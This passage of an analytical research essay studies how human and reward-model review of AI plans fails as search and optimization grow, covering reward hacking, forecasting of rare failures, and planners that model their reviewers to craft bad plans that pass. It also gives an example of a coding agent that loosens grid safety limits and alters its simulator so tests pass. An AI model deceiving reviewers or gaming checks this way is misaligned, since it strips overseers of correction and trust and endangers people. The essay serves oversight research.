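Part of this defense is reasonable. At an ordinary reading speed, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes, so an evaluator with three minutes could read roughly a fifth of it. Reviewers of long plans may be in a similar position. But a person who can look up one suspicious claim still has more information than a reward model that can't see the story. Khan and colleagues' judges could also question the consultant, and software marked which quotations came from the story. Hiding most of the story from the *policy* doesn't imitate any limitation of human review.

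The critique doesn't change the finding that people approved more wrong outputs after training. A planner that can't solve its task but still earns reward for approval may produce similar outputs. But the critique does undermine using these rates to forecast ordinary RLHF, where the model can usually also earn reward by getting better at the task.

The selected-error probability, b · f, is the share of wrong answers, b, multiplied by the false-approval rate, f. In the corrected run, b fell from 51% to 28%. Nobody has measured people's false-approval rate for the corrected model, but if it still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original human study, the selected-error probability would fall from 24% to 20%. If b stayed at 50%, the same rise in f would increase the selected-error probability from 23% to 35%.

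### Time, expertise and aids

Wen and colleagues' results also can't provide a curve, because the study measured the model only before and after training. A false-approval rate that rises from 47% to 70% may have leveled off or may still be rising toward 100%. The study didn't vary the evaluators' time or expertise either, so its rates apply only to evaluators like those it tested, working under the same time limits.

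Reviewers' accuracy can vary widely with the conditions they work under. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage but only three minutes to use it, and they were right about 59% of the time before RLHF. Khan and colleagues' judges could not read the story but had no such time limit, and they were right 78% of the time with a consultant chosen by best-of-16. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and selected their questions differently, but it suggests that verified quotations and time to think can help a reviewer more than a long document they can't finish.

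Filtering verdicts by the reviewer's confidence can also help. Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts on written debates when the judge was less than 75% confident. This left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on these was 94%. Confidence may be a less useful filter after a model has been trained against reviewers, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators became more likely after such training to approve wrong answers on QuALITY with complete confidence.

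Aids can also make judgments worse. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, AI judges committed to a solution of their own before scoring someone else's. This made judges that could solve the problem less likely to overrate the selected programs, but it made the weakest judge worse. If people respond the same way, asking reviewers to draft their own plan first would help experts and could mislead novices.

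Both human studies also screened their judges. Khan and colleagues kept 21 of 30, based on their agreement with each other and the quality of their explanations. Wen and colleagues kept 35 of 45 QuALITY evaluators, removing some who blindly agreed with the model, and 10 of 20 programmers. They also paid more for correct verdicts. Ordinary reviewers may therefore approve more bad plans. About half the answers in both experiments were wrong, so judges had reason to be suspicious, while a reviewer who rarely sees a bad plan may be less alert.

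### The missing experiment

Filling this gap would take an experiment with a fixed planner, tasks with a known ground truth, and people who review plans at several values of n. Programming tasks would work if researchers kept a thorough set of tests hidden from both the planner and the reviewers. Other kinds of plans would need a slower check, such as an expert audit.

One group of people would first approve or reject ordinary plans, and the researchers would train a proxy to predict their verdicts. The planner would then draw 4,096 candidates for each task. For n = 1, 8, 64, 512 and 4,096, the researchers would take the plan that the proxy ranks highest among n candidates. These values of n correspond to 0, 1.2, 3.2, 5.2 and 7.3 nats. A second group, whose verdicts were not used to train the proxy, would review the selected plans without knowing n.

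The researchers would record how the share of submitted plans that are bad, the false-approval rate on those plans, and the approval rate on good plans change as search increases. They would also compare the proxy's predictions with the second group's verdicts to see how much of the search went into exploiting errors specific to the proxy.

Estimating the false-approval rate takes the most data. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% with 80% power takes about 400 bad plans at each of the two values of n. If only 2% of submissions were bad, the planner would have to search on 20,000 tasks to produce 400 bad plans, so the tasks should be hard enough for search to fail often.

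As n grows, search may find good plans for the easier tasks, so the remaining bad plans come from harder ones. Reviewers might approve more of them because hard tasks are harder to check. To separate the effect of task difficulty from that of selection, reviewers should also judge a randomly drawn bad plan for each task on which search submitted a bad one. No reviewer should see the same task twice.

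With five values of n, this design needs 2,000 bad plans from the searches and 1,600 random ones for comparison, since the plans at n = 1 are already random and need no separate comparison set. Adding an equal number of good plans brings the total to 7,200 reviews, or 1,200 hours at ten minutes each. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments and used more than a thousand hours of annotators' time, so a study of this size is feasible.

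Reviewers should get the same instructions at every n, because one word strongly affected the AI judges. The proportion of bad plans among those they review should also stay the same, or a change in their alertness could look like an effect of search. A smaller follow-up at n = 1 and n = 512 could then vary that proportion, along with the time limit, the reviewers' expertise and the aids they have. It should include both values of n because an aid that helps reviewers catch ordinary mistakes may help little with plans that a long search has selected for approval.

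## Extrapolating a measured curve to more search

Measuring reviewers' errors takes more work as n grows, so a forecaster will usually fit a curve at small n and extend it. This can fail even if the planner, tasks, reviewers and search method stay the same, because data from short searches contain little information about the outputs that a longer search would select.

### From 1,000 candidates to 60,000

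The best published example of successful extrapolation is Gao and colleagues' test of their best-of-n formula, R(d) = d(α − βd). They chose and fitted the formula using only data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted gold rewards well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Their reinforcement-learning formula passed an easier test. They fitted its coefficients to low-KL data too, but they had already seen the high-KL results when they chose the formula.

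The best-of-n test was stringent enough to distinguish formulas that give similar results at small n. In the earlier made-up example, α was 0.6 and β was 0.15. A curve with the reinforcement-learning formula's shape, d(0.466 − 0.260 log d), matches that example's gold reward at n = 10 and at n = 1,000, and differs from it by at most 0.03 in between.

| Candidates n | Bits | d(0.6 − 0.15d) | d(0.466 − 0.260 log d) |
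|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 1 billion | 29.9 | −0.29 | 0.35 |

An experiment that stopped at 1,000 candidates could easily miss the difference, while one that reached 60,000 would probably detect it. At a billion candidates, search has made the outputs worse than the base policy's under one curve but not the other. Other pairs of curves could stay close up to 60,000 candidates and separate later.

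The successful forecast also covered only average gold reward. Extrapolated fits underestimated the proxy reward at high KL, so they would have forecast too small a gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues also estimated the rewards at every n from the same pool of samples for each question, so neighbouring points on the curve are not independent, and the point at n = 60,000 depends on one selected output per question.

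The best-of-n formula can't hold for unlimited search if gold rewards are normally distributed. The bound in Aouad and colleagues' proof implies that a divergence of K nats can move the average of a normal variable by at most √(2K) standard deviations, or √2·d, in either direction. The formula's loss grows with d², so it eventually exceeds this limit. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, that happens at d = 13.4, or 180 nats, but the formula could fail much earlier.

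### How far 16 bits goes

Going from 1,000 candidates to 60,000 adds 5.9 bits of search, from 10.0 to 15.9, and extends the curve by only 30% along the d axis. A planner that draws a billion complete plans uses 29.9 bits, so a forecast from the 2022 data would have to extend 14 bits beyond 60,000 candidates, more than twice the 5.9-bit extension that Gao and colleagues tested.

A strong planner can search much further by choosing one step at a time. If it writes a plan in 50 steps and keeps the best of 16 versions of each step, it applies 200 bits of selection but writes only 800 candidate steps. Reaching 200 bits by sampling whole plans would take about 10⁶⁰ plans.

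Optimizing the text directly can go further still. Kwa and colleagues took about eight hours on one graphics processor to find the high-scoring sequence mentioned earlier, which the base model would produce about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts, a rarity of 1,933 bits. Staged choice and direct optimization also change the kind of search, which adds problems beyond those of extending a curve.

### Forecasts from a small pilot

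Another approach is to model how selection works and estimate the model's inputs from a small labelled pilot sample. Iyengar estimates how task difficulty varies and how often the check approves good and bad candidates, then puts these into the exact success formulas described earlier. The usual alternative is to fit a power law to the pilot's success rates and extend it. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points over all values of n beyond the pilot.

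| Quantity forecast | Largest n | Iyengar's method | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with a simulated check | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Success with public tests, programming contests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Success with the original tests, HumanEval | About 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Success with a threshold on a model's score, software patches | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Success of the top-scoring software patch | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
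| Chance that any candidate is correct | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The simulated result extrapolates 8 bits beyond pilots of 32 samples per task. The power law does badly because it predicts that success will keep growing after false approvals have capped it. But the simulation favours Iyengar's method, since it generates the check's errors the way the method's formula assumes. With real tests on programming-contest problems, the method's advantage shrinks to less than a percentage point.

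For top-score selection, which is closest to a planner that ranks its plans, the power law was more accurate on average over the whole range, though both methods were off by about the same amount at n = 16. Iyengar's forecast depends on the upper tail of the scores, and the pilots had at most six attempts per task. Longer pilots require many agent runs. Iyengar found no public dataset with more than about 25 labelled attempts by one agent at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and estimates that collecting 64 per problem would take about 32,000 runs.

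A small pilot can also miss a false-approval rate that matters with more search. Suppose a planner never writes a good plan for certain tasks, and reviewers approve one in 10,000 of its bad ones. If it resamples until a plan passes, the selected-error probability on these tasks is 0.3% with up to 32 draws and 56% with up to 8,192. A pilot with 32 draws on each of 100 such tasks would contain no false approvals 73% of the time. Something similar may happen with real tests, since the measured false-approval rate on the programming-contest problems was zero for most tasks but much higher for a few.

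These errors are all in forecasts of success rates. With top-score selection, an error of two percentage points in the forecast success rate is also an error of two points in b(n), the chance that the submitted plan is bad. That may be acceptable if b(n) is 40%, but if b(n) is 1%, the forecast is almost useless for estimating it.

### Forecasting the most persuasive bad plan

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, can be used to forecast rare failures directly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to predict whether a model that had not misbehaved in a small test would do so on any of a large number of queries. For each test query, they measured the chance p that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This chance is above zero even for a query that the model nearly always refuses, so the test is informative before any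 failure occurs.

They convert each chance into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The method assumes that the maximum of many such scores approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard distributions for maxima. The logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is then close to a straight line, aψ + b, when ψ is large. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries:

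ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The slope a is negative, so this score rises with n.

For example, suppose p is one in a million for the worst query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Under the straight-line assumption, it falls by a third of its current value each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast for p is therefore about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

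Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of test size and deployment size they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude to 1.3 as the test grew from 100 queries to 1,000.

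Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and 34% of these forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. This supports fitting the tail separately from the bulk of the data.

To apply the method to plan review, a forecaster could replace queries with bad candidate plans and p with q, the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer approves the plan. The forecast would then be the approval rate of the most persuasive bad plan among n. However, q is harder to measure than p. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate p from the model's output probabilities without sampling answers. People provide no such probabilities, and telling a q of 1% from a q of 0.1% would take hundreds of reviews of the same plan. A model of the reviewers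 could estimate q with fewer human reviews, but the forecast would then include that model's errors in the upper tail of q.

Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study users who adapt their queries to the model. A planner satisfies this assumption for a given set of tasks if it draws independent candidates from a fixed base policy, but not if it learns from rejections. Their largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, or about 10 bits.

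### Small errors in spread, large errors in n*

The turnover formula estimates n*, the value of n at which the best-scoring incorrect candidate catches up with the best-scoring correct one. This estimate is especially sensitive to the formula's inputs. Suppose correct candidates score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.0. Lowering the standard deviation of incorrect scores from 1.3 to 1.2 then raises n* from about 260 to about 270,000.

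This sensitivity also matters at realistic amounts of search. If half the candidates are correct, the exact formula for top-score selection gives these success rates:

| Standard deviation of incorrect scores | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 75% | 77% |
| 1.3 | 71% | 58% |

With 500 test searches at n = 10, each success rate has a margin of error of about four points, which is as large as the difference between the rates. At n = 1,000, the difference is 19 points.

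Estimating the spreads well enough to calculate n* takes a great many labels. Suppose the true standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.25, so that n* is about 3,000, and the difference in means is known. With 100 labelled candidates of each kind, the 95% range for the difference in spread is about 0.03 to 0.47. The corresponding range for n* is from about 9 to far beyond any possible search. Even with 10,000 labelled candidates of each kind, the range for n* is about 850 to 15,000.

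The figures that Yano and colleagues published for real reward models show the same problem. For one 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scoring answers from Llama 3 8B, the average figures give an n* of about 125 on school mathematics and about 25,000 on competition mathematics. The variance of incorrect answers' scores on competition mathematics is published as 12, so the unrounded value could be anything from 11.5 to 12.5. Rounding alone therefore leaves n* anywhere from about 210,000 (at 11.5) to about 5,000 (at 12.5). For competition answers from Pythia 12B, a weaker language model, n* exceeds 10³⁰⁰.

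Yano and colleagues use n* to decide when to stop sampling. Their rule recalculates n* from the scores as candidates arrive, and stops when the number drawn reaches the estimate. This avoids a long extrapolation, but the estimates are still unreliable. On the problems where reward hacking had cut accuracy with the smallest Skywork model to 3.7% at n = 8,192, the stopping rule raised it to 7.9%, recovering about a third of the loss. Overall accuracy stayed the same.

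### Heavy-tailed error

A forecast from moderate n can also fail because extreme scores keep growing faster than the data suggest. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds the reward of best-of-n by a quantity that grows like (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is smaller for heavier tails. It is 2 for normal scores and 1 for exponential ones. The bound doesn't cover power-law tails, which are heavier still. For example, if the chance of a score above t is proportional to t⁻³, the top score grows roughly with the cube root of n. The next table shows how much these growth rates would multiply the top score, starting from n = 1,000.

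| Upper tail of the proxy score | At n = 60,000 | At n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Exponential | 1.6 | 3 |
| Heavier than exponential, θ = 1/2 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Power law, t⁻³ | 3.9 | 100 |

A heavier tail does no harm if it comes from true quality, but if it comes from error, more and more of the top-scoring outputs are ones that the proxy badly overrates.

Training against a proxy with heavy-tailed error can produce a very high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy and no gain in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, and they prove it by moving a little probability to extreme outputs. Suppose the proxy's error exceeds t with probability t⁻³ and is independent of true quality, which has a much lighter tail. A policy copies the base policy, except that it draws a share 10/t of its outputs from those with a proxy reward above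 t. These outputs alone add at least 10 to the average proxy reward.

For t = 1,000, the policy draws 1% of its outputs from the extreme group, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. For t = 100,000, it draws 0.01%, with a divergence of about 0.0024 nats. The proxy gain stays at least 10 while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. True quality barely changes, because almost all the outputs are the same as before and the extreme ones' high scores are due to error.

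A tight KL limit still keeps false approvals rare in this example because the policy changes so few outputs. But the high proxy reward and small divergence are not evidence that the plans have improved. Under a looser limit, Kwa and colleagues expect true quality would probably still end up near the base policy's level, because making rare overrated outputs more extreme earns more proxy reward than improving ordinary ones. They support this with a simple model rather than a proof.

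Best-of-n is less vulnerable because it can't multiply any output's probability by more than n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* concludes that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for the reward tails its bound covers. That result limits how fast the proxy reward can grow, but it doesn't guarantee that true quality improves.

A proxy score with a maximum, such as a predicted approval rate, also can't grow without limit. For bounded scores, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) defines a heavy tail as one with many outputs near the maximum, and gives each prompt its own tail index. A forecaster should likewise examine each task's tail separately, because pooling tasks can hide the few with unusual tails.

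Ordinary samples can't settle whether a proxy has a light or heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues found that a reward model's scores looked light-tailed on 16,000 responses from a chat model, but a sample of that size reaches only about 14 bits into the tail. Their plots for the same reward model on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out a heavier tail among text they didn't search.

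### Checks before trusting a forecast

Several inexpensive checks can expose a bad forecast before anyone relies on it.

1. **Forecast data that already exist or are easy to collect.** With a budget for n = 4,096, a forecaster can fit the curve up to n = 64, write down a prediction for the rest, and then collect the remaining data. Success would cover 6 bits of extrapolation. It would lend some support to a forecast 6 bits further on, at n = 262,144, but very little to one at a billion.

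2. **Fit other curves that match the data about as well.** If their forecasts at the target n differ by 20 points, the uncertainty is at least that large, however narrow each curve's own margin of error.

3. **Repeat the forecast with different tasks and candidates.** Jones and colleagues found that averaging forecasts from many test sets halved their error when predicting how often queries would exceed a given risk. Resampling the tasks in a single pilot also shows how much the forecast depends on a few of them.

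4. **Score a pool as large as the planned search.** Proxy scores need no human labels, so the forecaster can compare the predicted top scores with the real ones. Labelling the highest-ranked plans in the pool then tests the part of the distribution that the planner will use.

5. **Draw the pilot from the planner and tasks in question.** In one of Iyengar's tests, the aim was to forecast how many software problems at least one of a large group of AI systems would solve. When the pilot contained only a few of the oldest systems, every forecasting method gave figures that were far too low.

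6. **Use labels that don't depend on the proxy or the reviewers.** Gui and colleagues recommend their own tail test only as an audit before deployment, with independent checking of the true answers. They also warn that such a test could help someone optimize against a weak reward model.

7. **Compare the forecast's error with the error rate that matters.** A method that is usually within two percentage points can't show that a selected-error probability is below 1%.

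If the planner can run the full search on a few hundred tasks, labelling the submitted plans is better than extrapolating. The check in the fourth step already requires the planner to write and score most of the candidates, so the extra work is mainly labelling.

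## Planners that reason about their reviewers

Best-of-n benefits from a reviewer's blind spot only if one of its random candidates happens to fall into it. A superhuman planner, meaning one that outperforms people both at the task and at predicting other people, might instead work out what its reviewers overlook and write a plan to match. Curves measured with blind sampling would then understate its false approvals. The argument has four premises:

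1. Reviewers would approve some bad plans.
2. The planner can find such plans without drawing them by chance.
3. The planner's objective favours some of them over the good plans it could submit.
4. Reviewers can't tell these plans from good ones, even if they know about the problem and change how they review.

If any premise is false, the argument fails, though the curves could still mislead for other reasons.

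### Bad plans that would pass

Reviewers would almost certainly approve some bad plans. In Wen and colleagues' study, people approved 30% to 47% of wrong outputs even before the models were trained against human judgment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *AGI Ruin* that human raters make predictable errors, so the best predictive model of their ratings also predicts those errors. If so, a planner that learns to predict its reviewers well also learns where they make mistakes.

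Better reviewers may not solve this. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner estimates from personal judgment that there is about a 95% chance that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence. The estimate falls to about 90% if the grader is somewhat smarter than the planner.

Turner accepts one exception, a grader that gives full marks to one exactly specified plan and zero to everything else. A planner can't fool such a grader, but people who could specify the plan in advance would not need a planner.

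### Constructing a flaw instead of drawing it

If one plan in a billion has a flaw that reviewers miss, blind sampling needs about a billion draws on average to find one, but a planner that knows what such a plan looks like can write one on the first attempt.

Even partial knowledge of its reviewers can help a planner get a bad plan approved. Suppose a bad plan passes only if it gets 30 details right, such as which risks to mention and which to leave out. A planner that knows nothing about its reviewers gets each detail right half the time, independently of the others, while one with some understanding of them gets each right more often.

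| Chance of getting each detail right | One plan gets all 30 right | At least one of 60,000 plans does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (blind) | 1 in 1.1 billion | 0.006% |
| 60% | 1 in 4.5 million | 1.3% |
| 70% | 1 in 44,000 | 74% |
| 90% | 1 in 24 | Nearly 100% |

A planner that is right about each detail 70% of the time understands its reviewers only roughly, but each of its samples is 24,000 times more likely to find the flaw than a blind planner's. Repeated sampling is then enough to find it. A forecaster who measured only a blind planner, up to n = 60,000, would have almost no warning of this.

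The usual units of search don't measure the change well either. A planner that writes one plan has n = 1, which counts as no optimization on a best-of-n curve. If that plan always has a flaw found in only one in a billion of the blind planner's plans, the planner's KL divergence from the blind planner is at least 20.7 nats, about the same as best-of-n with n = 2.7 billion. But if the planner always reasons about its reviewers, its base policy already produces these plans, so its divergence from that policy is zero.

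The earlier ceilings on the selected-error probability still hold, but calculating them requires knowing what share of this planner's own outputs contain hidden flaws. Tests on a less capable planner can't establish that share. If it is one in ten, the ceiling for best-of-10 is already 65%.

The strongest evidence that optimizers can construct errors comes from reward models. Kwa and colleagues found high-scoring text that sampling would almost never produce, but they had full access to the reward model, and nobody has such access to a person's judgment. A planner would have to search against its own model of the reviewers. That model is also a proxy, so real reviewers would catch some of the flaws the planner constructed to get past them. Those rejections would help the planner correct its model, unless reviewers stopped trusting the planner first.

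Gao and colleagues call such deliberate manipulation of the proxy *adversarial* Goodhart. They warn that their laws might break down for more capable models because of it, and suggest that it could cause phase changes, or abrupt departures from the measured trends. A smooth curve up to 10 nats is therefore weak evidence about a planner that has since learned to model its reviewers.

The same problem limits Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy did not widen the proxy–gold gap. They note that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can be viewed as reweighting the initial policy's outputs, and suggest that a larger policy may start with a more accurate model of the human demonstrations it learned from. If so, size makes no difference to the gap as long as the initial policy imitates people who were trying to do the task well. The explanation gives no reason to expect the same of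 an initial policy that already reasons about what graders will accept.

### What the planner is trying to achieve

A planner that can construct a persuasive bad plan also needs a reason to submit it, and Turner argues that some designs provide one. In these designs, an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the designers want the actor to care about getting high evaluations. An actor that fully adopts this goal searches for anything that makes the grader's output high, including inputs that fool the grader. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the actor cares about raising the estimate, not about producing diamonds.

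Turner illustrates the difference with two imaginary children. Their mother makes one, "evaluation-child", care about doing things she would evaluate as working hard, and the other, "value-child", care about working hard. Evaluation-child gains by deceiving its model of its mother. Value-child may also judge its own plans, but it does so to work hard, and a plan that only looked like hard work would defeat that purpose.

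Turner objects to a planner whose goal is approval, but not to using grades in training. Rewards change a model's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal, so a planner trained on approval need not aim for it. Yudkowsky agrees that training on a precise objective doesn't reliably produce a system that pursues that objective, but he is more pessimistic because the system may end up pursuing something nobody intended.

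A planner with suitable values would have a reason to avoid fooling itself. In a follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner argues that an agent that values learning, for instance, will avoid inputs that would trick it into learning less. This helps only if training instils the right values. If a planner rewarded for making diamonds comes to value clear, shiny stones, it may honestly recommend a plan to make quartz. Reviewers still have to notice the difference, though the design puts less pressure on them.

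A planner that cares about approval may still submit good plans, and a more capable planner can find more of them. Suppose a planner looks for a good plan that would pass and, independently, for a bad plan that would pass. If it finds neither, it submits a bad plan that reviewers reject. The last three columns give the selected-error probability, depending on what the planner does when it finds both.

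| Planner's ability | Finds a good plan | Finds a bad plan that passes | Prefers the good plan | Picks at random | Prefers the bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 5% | 4% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| High | 95% | 95% | 4.8% | 50% | 95% |

At low ability, the planner's preference hardly matters, so it would be hard to detect with a test. At high ability, the preference determines whether the planner errs on one task in 20 or on nearly every task. If the planner prefers good plans, its false-approval rate still climbs from 5% to 95%, because it submits a bad plan only when it has found no good one, while its selected-error probability rises and then falls almost back to where it started.

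A planner that maximizes its chance of approval picks the plan most likely to pass. That plan may well be bad, because a bad plan can include whatever promises reviewers want to hear, while a good one has to include its real costs and risks. Thorough reviewers reduce this advantage because they can catch false promises.

### A theorem about fixed objectives

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue formally that a highly capable planner would favour bad plans. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. A designer gives an agent a proxy for the true objective, and the agent brings about whatever outcomes the proxy scores highest. They prove that a safe proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true objective, and argue that this minimum is far more than designers can supply.

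An agent's performance is "catastrophic" in the technical sense used here if its average true reward is below a chosen threshold between two levels. The first level is the best a policy can achieve when nobody has used any knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes to choose it. For example, a robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best a fully capable agent can achieve by maximizing an objective unrelated to the designer's. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be much worse, since the agent may rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Depending on the threshold, "catastrophic" could mean extinction or just a result somewhat worse than leaving things alone.

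One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards fewer outages and more passed simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The proxy improves while the risk of a serious blackout grows.

The theorem assumes the following:

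- The agent knows its environment and maximizes the proxy perfectly.
- The designer fixes the proxy in advance, without separate knowledge of the environment.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.
- The true rewards are also independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about.

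Let V be the safety threshold. Let ε be the average true reward from the best unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. Let p be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a fully informed agent could bring about any one particular outcome. If the agent's average true reward is at least V, then

bits of information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) · KL( Bern(V) ‖ Bern(ε) )

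where Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x, and the KL divergence is in bits. The divergence reflects how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The proxy therefore has to rank many safe outcomes highly, as a kind of contingency plan.

For example, if V = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, a safe proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two outputs provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 billion comparisons, while Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset had 300,000. But 4 billion bits is only 500 megabytes, which written instructions could in principle provide. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent would need far more, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, because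 they suppose that specifying one outcome could take terabytes. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on guesses like these.

It also depends heavily on the assumption that outcomes have unrelated rewards, but real preferences follow patterns. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known clusters and every outcome in a cluster has the same reward. The formula is the same, except that p becomes the chance of reaching a cluster. If p were one in 100 in the example, the minimum would drop to 400 bits, which is no obstacle. They argue that clusters may be no easier to reach than single outcomes, which is true if a cluster's outcomes are all attainable in exactly the same environments. That seems unlikely for broad clusters, such as "the factory works and nobody is hurt".

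The theorem supports the premise that a planner's objective can favour bad plans, but it doesn't model reviewers, so it can't show how many of those plans would pass. It also doesn't provide a curve, because it describes only an agent that optimizes perfectly. A separate result shows that, under a mild condition, some proxy combined with a limited amount of optimization does better than the uninformed policy, however little information the designer provides. That result doesn't include a method for finding the right amount of optimization.

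The theorem also doesn't cover cases where designers keep updating the objective while the agent works, or where a trained model runs with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues say in their abstract that their results apply to any objective from modern industrial AI development, but their conclusion leaves the safety of these fixed models to future work. Turner's distinction applies here too, because such a model may have been trained on an objective without pursuing it afterwards.

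### Is checking easier than planning?

If checking a plan is much easier than devising one, reviewers may be able to supervise a planner that is far better than they are. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check the solution. Engineers take years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but checking whether the site works properly is quick.

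Yudkowsky thinks this fails for plans from a superhuman AI. *AGI Ruin* argues that such an AI would consider options people never think of and act on a world people only partly understand. Someone from the thirteenth century could study the correct design of an air conditioner and still not see why cold air comes out. Reviewers could similarly read every step of a plan and miss its consequences because those depend on facts the reviewers don't know.

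Alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano debated under Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* whether checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. Wentworth argues that people assume checking is easier because they think of problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a computer program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

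Christiano replied that this shows only that borderline cases are hard to judge. If a client asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, the client can ask for a taller one. Likewise, a reviewer who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Christiano argued that in everyday life, people can review papers more easily than write them, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it.

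Wentworth answered that asking again is less promising against an adversary, who will look for cases that fool both the reviewer and the test. Reviewing a paper is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. Similarly, writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure.

Christiano agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is very hard, because an attacker can hide a flaw anywhere, so a defender has to check everything. But people can usually confirm a real flaw easily once it is pointed out, and AI systems can point flaws out. The alignment researcher Jan Leike relies on the same idea in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People miss many bugs in a large codebase, but they can much more easily judge whether a possible bug flagged by a language model is real.

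Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem illustrates both points. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found an error that nobody had tried to hide. Heawood's objection was convincing once he had made it.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that confirming a particular flaw is much easier than confirming that a plan has none. Reviewers need something close to the latter before they approve a plan. A critic that finds no flaws provides this assurance only if it would catch most of the flaws that the planner might use.

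Suppose reviewers alone approve 60% of a planner's bad plans. If a critic identifies the flaw in 80% of those plans and reviewers accept 95% of its correct objections, the false-approval rate falls to about 14%. If the planner can predict the critic and picks flaws that the critic finds only 10% of the time, the rate is about 54%. So a tester has to measure the critic on the flaws that this planner would choose, and also count how many good plans reviewers reject because of the critic's false objections.

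Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about the evidence. Christiano asked for flaws that are hard to recognize even after someone explains them. Entries in a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour did not qualify, because laypeople could quickly recognize the attacks he had looked at after someone pointed them out. Wentworth replied that the absence of examples proves little, since people would mostly fail to notice such flaws, and cited the unreliability of juries as a sign that people can't always tell which lawyer's argument is sound. But juries may also misunderstand or ignore the rules they are supposed to apply, so their errors are poor evidence about how well people can check arguments.

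Christiano's best suggestion was to make the question quantitative by looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognize, or that require particular expertise, in fields such as software security where a successful attack eventually confirms the flaw. Khan and colleagues took a step in this direction with debates in which criticism from a second copy of the model made judges more accurate, but those judges were not evaluating a superhuman planner.

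Part of the dispute is about how reliable checking needs to be. Christiano argued that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI. That is plausible when tasks repeat, mistakes are recoverable, and a planner that gets caught loses its position. If a single approved plan could cause irreversible harm, catching 90% of bad plans may be far from enough. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that their views on AI differ because Christiano is confident that checking is easy. If Wentworth shared that confidence, delegating work to AI would look fundamentally viable to him.

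### Rejecting what reviewers don't understand

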